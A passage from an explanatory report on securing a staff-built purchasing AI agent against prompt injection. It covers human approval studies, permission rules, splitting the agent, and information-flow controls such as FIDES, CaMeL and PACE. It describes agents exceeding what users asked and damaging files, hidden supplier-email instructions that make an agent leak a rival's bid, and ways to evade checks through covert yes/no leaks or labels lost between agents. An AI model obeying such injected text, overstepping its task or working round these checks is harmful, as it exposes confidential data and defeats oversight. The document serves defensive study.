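Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than an employee writing to a real supplier, because they were working in a test environment. But Anthropic also reports that its users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they may review a whole piece of work more carefully than a single step. A draft email is probably more like a plan than a line of code, though nobody has measured this for supplier correspondence.

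The information in an approval prompt affects how well a person can judge the request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests in office tasks that included procurement. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only invoice totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is allowed and the recipient is approved, so the request looks fine unless the volunteer knows where the file's contents came from.

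Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
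| The same facts, with one statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because plausible effects ranged from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than employees would meet at work, so employees may be less alert than the people in the study. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

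Letting people write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People in one group set their own "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Their rate of blocking the unwanted actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action one by one.

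The rules failed mainly because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which only postponed the decision for a person to make later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133. The study had no attacker, so it measures how people supervise an overeager agent, not how they resist an attack. The result is still a reason for an administrator to forbid the few things that must never happen, rather than leave the choice to each builder.

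People can also stop reading prompts that arrive too often or explain too little. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

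A company can test whether its approvers check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted by a tester. For the purchasing agent, the tester could occasionally put an invented rival's price in a draft and set the mail server to block the message if the approver sends it. If the approver sends three of these drafts in a row, reviewers should treat the agent as one that sends email without approval.

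### Repairing the purchasing agent

The purchasing agent starts with 27 combinations of data source, entry and exit. The company can make four changes that leave the agent able to do most of its job:

| Change | Data sources | Entries | Exits | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, as built | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Remove the web tool | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Stop outside images and links | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
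| Use an account limited to the 300 files | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6, without the bids |
| Have a person send each draft | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6, each needing a person |

Removing the web tool accounts for 15 of the 21 combinations that disappear, because the tool was both an entry and an exit. A reviewer who stopped with six combinations left could report a 78% reduction, but the worst path, from a supplier's email through the bids to the reply, would still work.

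Limiting the account's access removes the bids but doesn't change the count. The harm rating for the files then drops from 3 to 1, assuming the 300 files contain nothing more harmful than forms and tender notices.

All 40 bids are among the 11,700 files that the new account can't open, and a search for a competitor's name should now find none of them.

Old mail becomes the most harmful source, with a score of 6. The company can remove that source too, which leaves 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 combinations, but then the agent can't refer to earlier conversations.

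The builder can have a colleague send each reply by replacing the agent's send action with one that saves a draft. Injected text can't restore the send action, but the builder can, and under the older data policies an administrator can't prevent the builder from doing so. Drafts should be plain text, because an image might load when the colleague opens the draft, reopening a path for data to leak that the company had closed. Next to each draft, the colleague should see the supplier's question and the names of the files and messages the agent used.

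If 60 emails arrive in a day and each decision takes 33 seconds, as with the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, a colleague spends about 33 minutes a day approving replies. That is still much less time than the analyst's mornings, but the colleague could stop paying attention during any of the 60 decisions.

### Splitting the agent in two

A more thorough fix is to keep the supplier's text away from the part of the agent that can read company data. Meta's rule allows this because it applies to each session separately, but Meta gives no test results for such designs.

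In the split version, a *reading part* opens the email and its attachments, but can't access files or send anything. It produces only a supplier number and one of 12 question types, such as "when does the tender close" or "what has happened to my invoice". Questions of the twelfth type, "something else", go to a person. An ordinary program checks that the number exists and the type is on the list, and rejects any output that contains anything else.

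An *answering part* then starts a new session with only those two values. It looks up the answer and writes to the address on record for that supplier number. It never receives the email, so a supplier can't give it an instruction in words. To keep this true, the company also has to remove old mail and limit the answering part to files and table columns that only employees write.

Only 11 of the question types reach the answering part, because "something else" goes to a person. With 500 suppliers, an outsider can therefore send the answering part only 5,500 different messages. A tester can try every question type and check which data each answer uses, which would be impossible if the answering part received emails of any length and wording. If the answers are simple enough, the company may be able to replace the model in the answering part with a conventional program and 11 standard letters.

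The split makes the system less convenient. A supplier who asks about one invoice gets a list of all its open invoices, because the invoice number isn't passed between the two parts. An email with two questions may get only one answer or go to a person. The two parts also have to stay separate. If they share a notes folder, or the platform lets one call the other directly, the supplier's text can pass between them.

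An injected instruction can still make the reading part choose the wrong supplier number or question type. Because the reply goes to the address on record, the result is usually a puzzling email to another supplier about its own business. If the reply went to the sender instead, an attacker could ask about each of the 500 suppliers in turn. An attacker can also still read a supplier's answers by taking over its mailbox or getting a false address into the supplier table.

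The question types can also leak data by design. If one is "how many bids have you received", the agent will tell every bidder how much competition they face, without any attack. Microsoft's own software could still have flaws, though the answering part now holds fewer secrets that they could expose.

A later improvement is the most likely way for the path to reopen. Suppliers will complain about stiff replies, and somebody may add a comments field so that the part that reads company data and writes the replies can see what they asked. That field would carry the suppliers' own words to that part, so the reviewer would have to check the combinations of settings again.

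## Enforcing rules on data flow while the agent runs

*Information-flow control* leaves an agent's tools in place and blocks only the actions that would send particular data to the wrong person, whereas removing a part from the agent also blocks harmless requests that need it. Software outside the model labels each item the agent reads by secrecy and trustworthiness, carries the labels along while the agent works, and checks them before each action. Dorothy Denning published the mathematics in 1976, and researchers have recently adapted it to AI agents.

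Unlike a detection filter, which checks the wording, the labels record only where the text came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone".

### How the labels work

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each item of data two labels. One marks the item as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines items, the result is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read every item may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

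Nobody can reliably trace which input led a model to write a particular word, so the software gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything the model has read. A reply that never mentions the bids still carries their label if the agent opened them earlier.

Before the agent calls a tool that sends data, the software can make two checks:

- *Trusted action*: no untrusted text influenced the decision to call the tool.
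- *Permitted flow*: every recipient is allowed to read the data.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a tool that sends data run if it passes either of two checks. The first is that no outsider influenced the decision to send, in which case the user presumably meant to share the data. The second is that everyone receiving the data was already entitled to it. If a call fails both checks, the software blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

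### One email through the purchasing agent

Suppose the company adds these checks to the purchasing agent. Supplier A emails to ask when a tender closes, and hides an instruction in the email to include supplier B's bid price in the reply.

| What happens | Label on the new item | Label on everything read so far | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The run starts with the analyst's instructions | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone | |
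| A's email arrives | Untrusted; A and staff | Untrusted; A and staff | |
| The agent opens the tender notice | Trusted; anyone | Untrusted; A and staff | |
| It could now send A the closing date | | Untrusted; A and staff | Allowed, because A may read all of it |
| It obeys A and opens B's bid | Untrusted; B and staff | Untrusted; staff only | |
| It tries to send A the price | | Untrusted; staff only | Blocked |
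| It tries to put the price in a web address on A's site | | Untrusted; staff only | Blocked |

The model did what the attacker wanted, but the price stayed inside the company. The agent also could no longer tell A the closing date in that run, because it had already opened the bid.

Only the permitted-flow check is useful here. Every run starts with an outsider's email, so the trusted-action check always fails, and a company that required both checks would stop the agent from answering anyone.

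The labels also have to account for how the product handles triggers. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted, but a Copilot Studio trigger can put the builder's directions and the email's content in one message. If the software labelled that whole message as trusted, and the bid too because it sits in a company folder, the reply to A would pass the trusted-action check with B's price in it.

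Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, though their design can also check answers. The purchasing agent would need both checked, because an image in a chat answer can leak data.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 established the approach. Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and Costa and colleagues at Microsoft described FIDES. Both build on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A *privileged* model plans the work without seeing outside text, while a *quarantined* model reads outside text but has no tools.

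In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads anything else. The program might look up an invoice, have the quarantined model extract the payment date, and email the date to a named person. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL guarantees outside text can't add a step to the program, though it can affect which existing branch runs. Outside text can still change the data inside a legitimate step, such as the text of an email. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL therefore records each value's sources and permitted readers to check where the data may go.

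FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds. It stores untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass to a tool without reading them. If the plan depends on what a variable contains, the planner can have the quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The planner can also read the variable itself, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

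Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker's goals in four simulated workplaces. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent and none against FIDES. The checks were expensive in completed work:

| Ordinary tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
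| Plain agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

In the plain agent with checks, one item of outside text can taint everything after it. Hiding text in variables let the agent complete some of the tasks it had lost, and a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's lead from 8 points to 16. Some of the remaining failures were intended, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks should prevent.

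CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL with GPT-5.6 Luna completed 57% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 74% for an undefended agent. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, CaMeL completed between 0% and 4% of tasks with each of three current models.

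### Counting approvals instead of failures

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, argue that these comparisons are unfair. Agents in real use often ask a person before doing anything consequential, while the tests compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that never has to ask. Kolluri's team therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need.

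With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. Adding label checks to the same agent cut this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. The researchers also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the rules in advance. It completed 59% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent that always asked.

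PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to vouch for an email once, instead of approving ten actions that follow from it. That saves time, but the person has to judge whether the email hides an instruction. The calculation assumes that people approve the right actions and stop the wrong ones, but experiments on approval prompts give little reason to expect this. People may give each prompt more attention when there are fewer of them. A blocked reply from the purchasing agent would have to wait until a colleague looked at it.

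### Who decides the labels

The guarantees hold only if the labels are right. Labeling was easy in the FIDES test because Costa and colleagues could mark a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company can't label its data this way because it has no list of future attacks.

Some labels can come from existing records. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. A file's label could likewise be based on its permissions, but any oversharing would then carry over into the label. If somebody once made a public link to a bid, the bid would be labelled as readable by anyone.

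For the purchasing agent, the safest default is to mark every company file as staff-only. Somebody would then have to mark which of the 300 useful files suppliers may see, and give each supplier access to its own invoices. Until then, the agent would refuse to answer even simple questions, but overlooking a file would lead to a complaint rather than a leak.

Schneider and colleagues propose that a tool's developers write its labels, because they know what the tool does, while a central security team sets minimum levels. They want the security team involved because developers tend to choose whatever labels let their tool run. The analyst who built the purchasing agent has the same incentive and knows less about the connectors.

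### Permitted tools that break a rule together

Schneider and colleagues' system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, rejects conflicting sets of tools before an agent starts. While the agent runs, the system records the highest secrecy level of anything the agent has read and whether any of it must stay inside the organisation. Neither record can be relaxed during the session. If the agent then tries to send data outside when this is prohibited, the system ends the session.

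In one of the paper's three worked examples, an agent reads public documents, looks up employees' salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. Each tool is permitted, but the salary data makes the upload a violation. Under the paper's rules, however, the earlier stage would have kept the database tool and the upload tool out of the same session. The example therefore explains how the runtime check works without showing that it catches anything the earlier stage misses. The researchers didn't test the runtime check against attackers.

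The paper's reply to the complaint that the system blocks too much is that people can notice and correct a wrongly blocked task, but can't take back leaked data. This argument is more persuasive for rivals' bids than for closing dates. The system also uses a single scale from "public" to "restricted", so it can't represent a rule that supplier A may see its own invoices but not supplier B's.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives stronger evidence that rules about combinations matter. The system works out what a tool can do from its description, its behaviour in trial runs and its source code. It then applies logical rules to determine whether to admit the tool and, later, whether to allow each call, based on the task and the earlier calls. In one example, the rules admit a database tool and a tool for updating GitHub projects, but block the agent from copying database records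 into a project.

The test used 16 tools, eight of them malicious, and 20 scenarios, eight of which involved several steps. With all its rules, ToolGuardian judged every scenario correctly. Without the reasoning about combinations, a version written in ordinary code still got all 12 single-step scenarios right but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones. A version that relied on a language model's judgement got all 20 scenarios right with its explicit rules and 15 without them, even though it had the same facts about the tools both times.

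Ravindran and Deochake wrote the scenarios alongside the rules and acknowledge that the perfect score shows only that the rules work as intended. The rules were also strict about admitting tools, rejecting two of the eight harmless ones and restricting the other six even with the fullest evidence.

### Checking each call just before it happens

PACE decides immediately before a tool call, when the exact recipient and content are available. Li and colleagues argue that no earlier review can be conclusive for some tools. Their example is an email tool whose written description includes instructions for the model on composing the message. The code is identical whether those instructions are to use a template, which is harmless, or to copy in a password, which is malicious.

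The software makes two checks. One traces where the data in the call came from and looks for a route from secrets or outside text to a risky action. The other compares what the call would do, and to whom, with what the user's request authorised.

| Result on AgentDojo | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that succeeded, undefended | 48.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
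| Attacks that succeeded, PACE | 0.0% | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| Tasks completed, undefended | 62.6% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| Tasks completed, PACE | 59.7% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

Each attack rate is for the group of attacks that succeeded most often. Unlike FIDES and CaMeL, PACE kept nearly all of the useful work. Across eight benchmarks, it had the lowest or joint-lowest attack rate in 76 of 79 comparisons, though one group of attacks on the GPT model still succeeded 31% of the time. An attacker who could revise failed attempts succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it. With so few targets, the true rate with PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

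The version that Li and colleagues tested is looser than the one their proof covers, because it can allow a call that the tracing check has blocked if the authorisation check approves it. An experiment on a smaller set of tasks shows why they wanted this. Tracing alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but cut completed tasks from 77% to 14%. The authorisation check alone also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 65% of tasks. On the AgentDyn tasks in the same experiment, full PACE halved the completion rate, so it doesn't always keep the loss of completed tasks small.

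PACE would have less basis for blocking a leak from the purchasing agent. A supplier's email can't count as an authorised request, so the authority would have to come from the analyst's standing instructions, which are to answer whoever writes in. PACE would then have to recognise secret content in the reply. It can find exact copies and some encoded ones, but Li and colleagues say it can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a value split into pieces. A reply that called B's price "just under two million" might get through.

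### Analysing the program before it runs

A check at run time covers only the route an agent takes during that run. AgentSecGraph, which Cui (2026) describes in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, examines an agent's source code to find possible routes before the agent runs. It works backwards from each sensitive operation, such as sending data or running a command, to check whether text supplied to the agent could reach it. It also looks for safeguards along the way, such as a list of permitted values.

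Cui ran it on 67 public agent projects. In 51 minutes on a laptop, it found 23,866 sensitive operations. There was evidence that outside input might influence 41% of them, and signs of a safeguard for 13%. These operations are places to check for vulnerabilities, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Cui reproduced 22 behaviours by hand or in controlled tests and confirmed one vulnerability, with another awaiting disclosure. The other 20 didn't qualify as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or limits on use.

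The analysis mostly follows data within a small part of a program. It linked 84% of operations that write files to outside input, but only 11% of calls to external tools, which matter most in a staff-built agent. It also needs source code, so the vendor of a no-code platform could use it on its own software, but the analyst, who has only a settings page, could not.

### What can get past the checks

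FIDES stops an agent from copying secret data directly, but an outsider may still learn something about the data from which tools the agent uses or in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every visible action once the agent has read a secret.

Garby and colleagues show how a program in CaMeL could exploit the same weakness. A variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if a customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so it keeps its "public" label and a later step can email the answer. CaMeL also retries after blocking an attempt, and whether it blocks one can depend on a secret. An attacker who can repeat this learns one yes-or-no answer each time and can work out a price in about twenty rounds.

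One remedy is a programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that labels follow data through every operation. An agent written in this language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The proof still allows a small leak, because whether a program finishes can reveal something about the data it handled.

Data can also lose its labels when it passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent safely handled the database text as data, but then included it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. In a wider test, passing outside text through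 a separate channel, with its labels attached, reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0%. The rate for agents without CaMeL was 12.9%.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. The 0.2% that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured came from an extension of AgentDojo, whereas Li and colleagues recorded attack rates of up to 36% against CaMeL on AgentDojo itself. Differences in how the teams configured CaMeL and counted successes probably explain much of the gap. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful after the software has blocked it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes another fault, in which the attack text replaces the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so even a perfectly safe agent fails the task.

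### What a builder can use today

These systems are research prototypes, and their published tests used benchmarks, example tools or source code rather than agents made in a no-code product. Ravindran and Deochake list enterprise automation tools among the settings that still need study. A professional developer could build on the code and tutorial Microsoft has released for FIDES, but the analyst can't add FIDES to Copilot Studio from a menu.

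Copilot Studio's controls only partly enforce rules on data flow while an agent runs. A data policy can't detect whether a particular reply contains text from a bid. A policy that keeps Copilot away from confidential files checks a file's label when the software reads it, but doesn't carry the label through to the reply. Splitting the agent in two comes closest to enforcing the rules, because it restricts what the reading part can pass on, much as FIDES limits its quarantined model to answers in a fixed form.

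If a vendor says that its no-code product controls information flow, the reviewer can ask:

- Does the product label the content of an incoming email as untrusted, even when a trigger delivers it in the same message as the builder's directions?
- Does a file's label stay with the text after the model summarises or translates it?
- Does software outside the model check the label before every exit, including chat answers and web requests?
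- Does the label survive when one agent passes text to another?

The reviewer can test the answers by putting an invented price in a staff-only file. From an outside address, the reviewer asks the agent for the price, then for a rough description of it, then for the same information through a second agent. If any of these requests reveals the information, the product isn't enforcing the label on that route, and the company still has to close the route by changing the configuration.
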